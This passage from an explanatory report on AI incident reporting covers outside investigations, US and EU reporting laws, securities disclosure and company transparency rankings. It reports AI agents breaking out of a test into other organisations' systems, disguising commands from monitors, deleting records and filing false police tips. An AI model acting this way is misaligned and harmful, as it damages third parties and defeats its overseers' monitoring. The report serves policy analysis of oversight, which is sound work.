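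**Freedom to publish.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it also commented on emphasis and tone. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it hadn't, except where the text noted a cut. Readers can't verify that statement, but three named researchers risked their reputations by making it.

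**Payment and other ties.** The team took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They also have views of their own, and one called the attack a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

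**Choice of questions.** The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI added the one about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour, which is fair but could shift some of the blame to the test. The list left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the main model to find out, because the company has encrypted it and restricted access to it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned fixes would work, and that this could take weeks or months.

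### Tests that outsiders run themselves

An outside tester that runs its own experiment chooses the questions and keeps the logs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this with models that developers provide. In August 2026 it reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

The number of runs makes the result much more useful than a list of incidents, because it gives a rate. Ten in 122 is about 8 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would overstate the share of runs at 16 percent, because some runs contained several actions. The 8 percent is also not comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because Anthropic counted only runs that led to breaches of real organisations, a much narrower category.

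In September the institute published results from simulations with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This complicates OpenAI's system card for Astra, because OpenAI's own test with a forbidden target had ranked the two models in the opposite order.

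Both results may be right. The tests presented different temptations, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts, so skill could explain part of the gap the institute found. Astra may also have treated its surroundings as possibly simulated. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would conclude that the newer model was safer in this respect, while the institute's result shows that the ranking depends on the situation. For the institute's tests, Astra's system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12 percent, so the 29.2 percent figure presumably covers a different set of runs.

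Outside testing can also cause the kind of incident it is meant to detect. OpenAI disclosed that two external testing partners had found cases in which its models reached the public internet during the partners' evaluations. The partners' own arrangements had contributed to the problem.

### Depending on the company's permission

Outside investigators can still see only what a company lets them see. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates and supplied the records, and the UK institute can't test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access. Companies are more likely to invite outsiders in when they expect a good result, so the incidents they investigate may not be typical.

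The right to publish limitations gives outside investigators some leverage. The investigators' early drafts said that their records were incomplete and their conclusions therefore uncertain. OpenAI could have published with those caveats, but instead it invited the investigators back twice and eventually provided nearly all the transcripts they needed. Victims' logs offer another check, which the developer doesn't control.

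That reply works only once a company has agreed to an investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, argues that the voluntary investigations were useful but too narrow. It recommends that governments require independent investigations after serious incidents and near misses, and specify which data developers must keep.

In September 2026 the companies offered a voluntary alternative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it instead of arriving after something had gone wrong. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

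Embedded evaluators could remove one of the main weaknesses of the Hugging Face investigation. Someone inside OpenAI on 27 June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue. But evaluators would need access to security alarms as well as finished models, and the right to publish without the company's approval. Working beside the same people for months could also make them less willing to criticise. The first useful evidence that the pledges make a difference would be a published report by an embedded evaluator that includes findings the company disliked and states the terms on which the evaluator worked.

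### Employees as a source

Employees already see what happens inside a company, so interviews with them can reveal events that outside investigators aren't allowed to study. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several mentioned that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period the investigators were allowed to study.

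Staff have also revealed incidents that a company kept quiet. In July 2024 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives reasoned that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

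Confidentiality agreements make such disclosures rarer. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but some agreements have gone much further. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise.

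US securities rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the SEC. A California law in force since January 2026 adds protection for employees of leading AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Their employers can't punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't give the same protection to reports made to journalists or by engineers in other roles.

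An employee's account can be wrong or partial, and readers usually can't judge an anonymous source's motives. Such an account is most useful when it includes a document, a date or a specific event that the company has to confirm or deny. OpenAI's staff could have supplied all three about the alarm of 27 June, two months before the company published it.

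## What the law requires companies to report, and to whom

California's AI safety law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials said OpenAI didn't have to report the breach. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules cover more kinds of incident. Readers can interpret a company's silence only if they know which events it had to report and whether those reports would be public.

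### Which developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them detailed steps for complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

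All three laws use training compute to decide which models are subject to the strictest requirements. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o falls between the two thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is below both.

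Developers rarely publish training compute any more, so outsiders often can't tell whether a law covers a particular model. The EU Act could help a little. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. If a model is on the list, that would suggest it crossed the threshold, although the Commission can add smaller models for other reasons.

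California's fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier draft of the law set the threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Compute thresholds exclude many models that could still cause harm. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this demonstration and calls for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them. Such reporting would be harder to enforce because nobody may be monitoring a model that runs on a private computer.

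### What triggers a report

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe in specified cases, or dangerous deception of the developer | Closely modelled on California's | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cyber breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
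| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a law enforcement or public safety agency | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No individual reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

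The fines differ far more than the deadlines. Legislators cut the maximum fine in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. In California, a company probably worries more about the investigation that follows a violation than about the fine.

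SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework. This gives some legal force to documents that were previously just promises, but it also gives companies another reason to keep those promises vague.

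Models that a company uses only internally get less public scrutiny. Under SB 53, large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to the same legislative analysis, these summaries are confidential, and legislators removed a requirement to publish the assessments. The EU Code asks developers to describe how they use a model internally, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither set of rules specifies what companies should report about internal use. So a short, vague summary might be enough to comply.

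Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, starting in 2028. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement, which would have begun in 2030, from SB 53. A weakness in all these reporting rules is that the developer first decides whether an event counts. An auditor could look for events the company had wrongly decided not to report, but would need access to its incident logs, not just the finished reports.

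### The Hugging Face breach under two laws

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). SB 53 has four triggers:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
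3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

The first three clearly didn't apply. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

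The fourth is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that this exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but ExploitGym was designed to measure skill at exploiting software. Snow also spoke 16 days before the outside investigators reported that agents had disguised some of their commands and results. OpenAI could reply that the disguising didn't affect the logs its monitors read, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The official conclusion may still be right, but it depends more on a judgement about risk than on the fact that the breach began in a test.

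A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is a reasonable aim for a law about catastrophes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the breach.

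The EU rules fit the breach better. Under the Code, which specifically mentions cyberattacks, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU but doesn't give the date or the provision, which was most likely this one. OpenAI identified its agents' role in the breach on 20 July, so the five days would have ended on 25 July. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August.

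Neither law gave the public earlier information in this case. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July, before either reporting deadline. If the breach had met California's threshold, OpenAI could have sent the state a confidential report without telling the public. SB 53 and the EU Code require reports to government, so neither would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

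Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Events have partly supported both men. The breach involved one of the largest developers, as Wiener had feared, but the worm demonstrated in Toronto used models that a law based on size would not cover.

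OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has proposed that serious incidents include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare one, and the word "could" might extend it to some near misses. It would probably exclude Claude's false tip to the police and its visa applications, since the model submitted ordinary forms and took no confidential information.

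### Compute and energy records

The EU AI Act requires developers to keep a record of much of the information that outsiders have to estimate. The technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include the model's number of parameters, the computing resources and time used to train it, and its known or estimated energy consumption. The Code's standard form also includes questions about how the developer measured these quantities.

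A developer has to give these records to the AI Office on request, but the Act doesn't require it to publish them. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training, which doesn't cover compute. The AI Office could therefore check a closed model's chip-hours the way DeepSeek-V3's were checked, but an outside researcher couldn't.

Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the AI Office may know no more than outsiders about how much compute it took to train the exempt models.

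A company may estimate its energy use from the training compute instead of metering it, so the energy and compute figures in its records may not be independent. Unless the AI Office asks for the records, it is possible that nobody outside the company will ever check them.

### Federal requests without penalties

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law. Instead, the federal government made a series of requests to developers in late September and October 2026, with varying pressure to comply.

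Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications and the false police tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). RMF24 reports in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* (in Polish) that the Force called reporting a duty but specified no penalties.

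Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Trump set up the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations. Hoefer reports that the task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

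The most detailed request is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. The last three cover reporting:

- **Affected parties:** Developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if that party wasn't the final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident.
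- **Government:** After making any reports the law requires, developers should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to computer systems.
- **The public:** Developers should publish information when and where the law or other rules require it.

The first of these fills a gap in the California and EU rules. OpenAI's email to a public tip inbox about the Medicare breach would count as a notification, but a late one that gave the agency's staff little to work from. The third adds little for readers, because in most cases nothing requires publication.

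Voluntary guidance can still affect a company in court. The National Law Review article predicts that these practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A plaintiff could then argue, for example, that a company without tamper-resistant logs fell short of a standard the government had published.

The NIST office that receives the voluntary reports is in a weak position to use them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year. Two former officials say it also has a new, informal duty to report to a White House office. It has stopped publishing its research, so the reports it collects probably won't be made public soon.

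According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also agreed in 2025 to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It is unclear how they have used the agreement.

Congress could replace these requests with a law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that after the November elections, large majorities in both houses might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. He is less hopeful about a strong general AI bill, because overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

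### Failures in securities filings

Companies listed in the US have to tell investors about events that are "material", meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider them important. If an event might cause a loss, its materiality depends on how likely and how large the loss would be. An AI incident that has done no damage can therefore be material if it makes a very large loss more likely.

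Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often known AI incidents appear in securities filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. They matched 307 of these to 21 listed US companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

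| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item at Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to a specific disclosure, nor did any of the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content.

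Many of the other 300 incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, so we can't conclude that companies illegally concealed them. Alphabet alone accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents, and a chatbot's false answer may embarrass the company without noticeably affecting its profits. Chincholikar and Chawla don't judge whether any incident was material or any company broke a rule. They also excluded earnings calls, company blogs and press releases that weren't filed, so investors may have learned of some incidents in other ways.

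The general language is less informative than its frequency suggests, because it matched both the technology and the type of harm in the incident in only 84 of the 278 cases. For instance, a company might warn about errors in generative AI after one of its recommendation systems had harmed children.

A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the "legal consequence" row, so the study puts the number of disclosures it found at between five and seven. The search may also have missed some. A check of every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents found no missed disclosures, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7 percent, or roughly 21 more disclosures. Even then, about nine in ten incidents would be impossible to identify from the filings.

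Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance, so the study can't show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often.

The biggest limitation for AI developers is that the sample excludes 243 incidents at private companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private throughout the study period. The sample also relies on news coverage, which many control incidents may never receive.

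Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information. If a listed developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim might have to report it while the developer doesn't, unless the break-in is material to the developer for some other reason, such as a likely lawsuit.

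*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, with examples including systematic model failures and major service outages. It also proposes adding a separate item for AI incidents to the form companies use to report important events, and reversing 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting. The last proposal matters most for OpenAI, which is one of the largest developers and still private. None of the proposals would reveal incidents that are immaterial to investors, even if they might be useful to safety researchers.

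### Reading the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

A US prospectus must describe the main risks to the business, and Anthropic's investors would expect to learn about rogue agents and failed safeguards in the risk factors section. It matters whether that section describes a risk as something that "could" happen or something that already has. Anthropic had already disclosed the breaches of three organisations, the visa applications and the false police tip by the time it filed its prospectus publicly. A warning that its models "could" enter other people's systems would be true, but an investor would learn much less from it than from a statement that they had done so.

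A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that a company could mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialised. The case began with a software flaw, discovered by Google in 2018, that had exposed private data from its Google+ social network. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, and didn't mention the flaw. Investors sued after the Wall Street Journal revealed it, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

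That precedent gives a listed AI developer a stronger reason to disclose a known failure than a $1 million fine does. It applies only when the omission matters to investors, and it doesn't cover incidents the company hasn't found. A risk factor that mentions past incidents also doesn't have to give their timeline, scale or cause, so readers would still have to look for those in the incident reports.

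### What GovAI would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations for the state and EU reporting regimes. The table lists each one with a case from 2026 in the right-hand column.

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses mandatory | An alarm on 27 June showed OpenAI's agents communicating during a test, and the test continued |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach started in an internal evaluation |
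| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose its investigators and limited the dates they could study |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent acted | Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it when it disclosed the breach |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Agents were able to delete message-board entries before OpenAI copied the board |
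| Test safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | A law firm advised companies to run investigations through lawyers to keep them confidential |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic's July report promised better monitoring, with no test of whether it worked |

The first two recommendations would have helped most in the Hugging Face case. A regulator that learned of the 27 June alarm would have had about two weeks to ask why the test was still running. The others improve what people learn after an incident, which helps prevent the next one.

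Near misses are also the hardest category to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm. Read literally, that definition could include every blocked attempt by an agent to open a forbidden file. A developer supervising millions of agent runs might send thousands of trivial reports, and an office with a $10 million budget would struggle to find the important ones. One solution is to require reports only when an agent gets past at least one safeguard, and to leave the rest to a voluntary channel. The agents' messages on 27 June would have met that test.

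### Should a report protect the company?

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from some consequences of an act, in this case reporting its own failure. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. As an incentive in voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

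The main objection is that liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other rules. A company that could escape liability by filing a report might spend less on preventing incidents. Victims would also lose their legal claims without having had a say in the decision.

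Much of this dispute depends on whether the safe harbour protects the incident or only the report. If it protects the incident, Hugging Face couldn't sue OpenAI over the break-in once OpenAI had reported it. If it protects only the report, Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's report as evidence, but could still sue using its own logs and other records.

US aviation law comes close to the second approach. Courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, but the parties can use the facts its investigators recorded. A separate scheme lets pilots avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Investigators still get candid accounts, even though airlines and their passengers go to court after crashes.

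The comparison with aviation is imperfect because aviation investigators can examine wreckage and recorders that the airline doesn't control, whereas an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own agents. If a safe harbour also covered the underlying logs, a victim might have no evidence to prove its case. The protection would therefore have to cover only the report, and it would work better alongside GovAI's rule on preserving data.

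It is also unclear how much liability discourages companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings of May and June without any safe harbour, but only after Hugging Face had made the breach public and while politicians were demanding answers. It was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which nobody outside the company had noticed, but it is unclear whether fear of lawsuits contributed to the delay. A pilot could test this by giving safe harbour only to reports made within a short deadline, then checking whether companies report incidents that nobody else has found.

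## Comparing companies, and what transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much AI developers tell the public about their main foundation models, which are large models that other products build on. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions, most recently in December 2025. That edition covers models the companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so its scores reflect what companies disclosed in mid-2025 and may not match what they disclose now.

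### How a company earns points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company earns as much for publishing its organisation chart as for publishing its training compute.

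Two researchers separately scored every indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and additions raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

A company earns a point for disclosing something specific enough, whether or not it is true. The researchers don't check figures against company records. A company can also earn a point by saying it lacks the information and naming who has it, such as the cloud supplier that knows how much electricity a training run used.

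Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Compute indicators met, out of 9 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 1 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | Company |
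| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | Researchers |

The average score is just under 41. It is 54 for companies that wrote their own reports and 25 for the rest. Part of the gap exists because a company can use its report to publish something new, which the researchers couldn't have found. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. On six indicators that require something already public, such as released weights or a change log, the companies that wrote reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points compared to 3.5.

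The researchers may also have missed some public information. Both a human team and an AI agent searched for the six companies' disclosures. On average, the agent found relevant material the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material the humans had found on 8. The final reports combined both searches, but a score of zero can still mean that both missed a disclosure.

The wide range of scores only partly supports Wan and colleagues' conclusion that transparency depends mostly on how much a company cares about it. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and none of the three competes closely with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable model. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but OpenAI might lose more by doing so. Google told the researchers that FLOP figures, combined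 with other details, could help rivals work out its methods.

IBM and Google also have partnerships with the Stanford centre that houses the index. The paper discloses these partnerships and says they didn't affect the results. The centre publishes every company's report, so readers can check the scoring.

### What the companies disclosed about compute

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for the final training run and for the whole project, including experiments. They were also the only two to give the total cost of building their models. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trials of different settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. The final pre-training run took a fifth of the total, near the top of the range Denain and Wu found for three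 other developers, although the totals for those developers cover only research compute.

Writer reported a total of $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues infer that about 80 percent went to the final run, but Writer didn't say that all the compute was for that run.

Both projects were tiny compared with those of the largest developers. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run alone was about $480 million. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

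A company with a low compute score may still have published useful information. Meta reported 7.38 million hours on H100 chips for Llama 4 but got no point for the amount of compute, presumably because the indicator requires a figure in FLOP, which readers could roughly estimate from the hours. Mistral had published the emissions from training Mistral Large 2, but the index scored Mistral Medium 3 and gave the company zero for compute and environmental impact. Google's figure for the energy used by a Gemini prompt didn't count either, because the energy indicator covers training.

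### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the researchers, presents this as a real decline, though it asks readers to keep "this change in criteria in mind". The paper is more careful, saying that the fall could also come from changes in the indicators, the companies scored and the way information was gathered.

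Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. They also made several stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Most of the 17-point drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers, and five of them weren't in the 2025 edition. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points, and even that drop is between scores on mostly different questions.

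The nine companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other four each lost fewer than 10. Mistral's fall partly reflects its switch from an open model in 2024 to a closed one in 2025, and the change from a report written by Mistral to one written by the researchers.

Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the average, because the question is the same each year. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed the training compute and electricity use of its earlier model, but disclosed neither for its new one. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).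 Some large developers probably did become more secretive, but by much less than 17 points on average.

### A ranking of safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both how well they manage risk and how much they disclose. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach. Seven outside experts reviewed 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

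Eight companies appear in both indices. The ranks below count only those eight.

| Company | Transparency rank, 2025 | Safety rank, 2026 | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | C |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | C |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 | F |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | D− |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 | F |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | F |

The largest disagreement is over DeepSeek. It earned transparency points by explaining how it built its model, including the architecture and hardware. But it met none of the seven indicators on monitoring after release, and the Future of Life Institute says it has published no safety framework. DeepSeek is therefore a relatively good source on compute but a poor one on failures, a difference that a single transparency score doesn't show.

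OpenAI and Google swap places for a similar reason. Google disclosed more about its training data and how outsiders can access its models. OpenAI published more about risks, and the safety index ranks it first for risk assessment because it tests broadly and uses outside testers.

Some of the differences may reflect real changes between the two editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The safety index doesn't include IBM, which scored highest on transparency, so the comparison can't show whether the most open company is also among the safest.

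The safety grades are harder to check than the transparency scores. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, so they can treat a serious weakness as more important than a missing document. But readers can't recalculate the result, because there are no fixed weights and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

Grades also depend partly on whether a company cooperates. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, the four lowest-ranked companies in the table, didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which often releases its models openly, said the index didn't suit its way of developing them. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, but that doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework. The same article ranks DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, while the institute's scorecard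 shows the reverse, so the scorecard is the better source for ranks.

### Why counts of published failures can't rank companies

Neither index ranks companies by how many failures they have published. A company can publish a failure only if it finds it and then decides to disclose it, so:

published reports = failures × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two companies run similar numbers of AI agents for a year.

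| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 50% | 10% |
| Failures detected | 50 | 20 |
| Share disclosed | 80% | 25% |
| Published reports | 40 | 5 |

Company A has half as many failures as Company B but publishes eight times as many reports. A newspaper that counted reports would wrongly name Company A as the more dangerous one. Company B could keep looking safer by continuing to search poorly for its failures, without hiding any more than it already does.

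Comparing one company with itself over time has the same problem. If Company A cut its failures to 80 the next year but detected 90 percent of them, it would publish about 58 reports instead of 40, a 44 percent increase even though its agents had become safer.

The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic is responsible for four of the nine cases in the timeline above, OpenAI for three, and Google and Meta for one each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have none. But Anthropic found its fourth breach only after greatly expanding its search, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek has searched on that scale. DeepSeek and xAI also met none of the transparency index's seven indicators on monitoring after release, which include whether a company discloses security and misuse incidents. OpenAI met five and Anthropic four.

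Outsiders can't tell from the count whether Anthropic's or DeepSeek's agents misbehave less, because they don't know what share of misbehavior each company detects or discloses.

### What would make counts comparable

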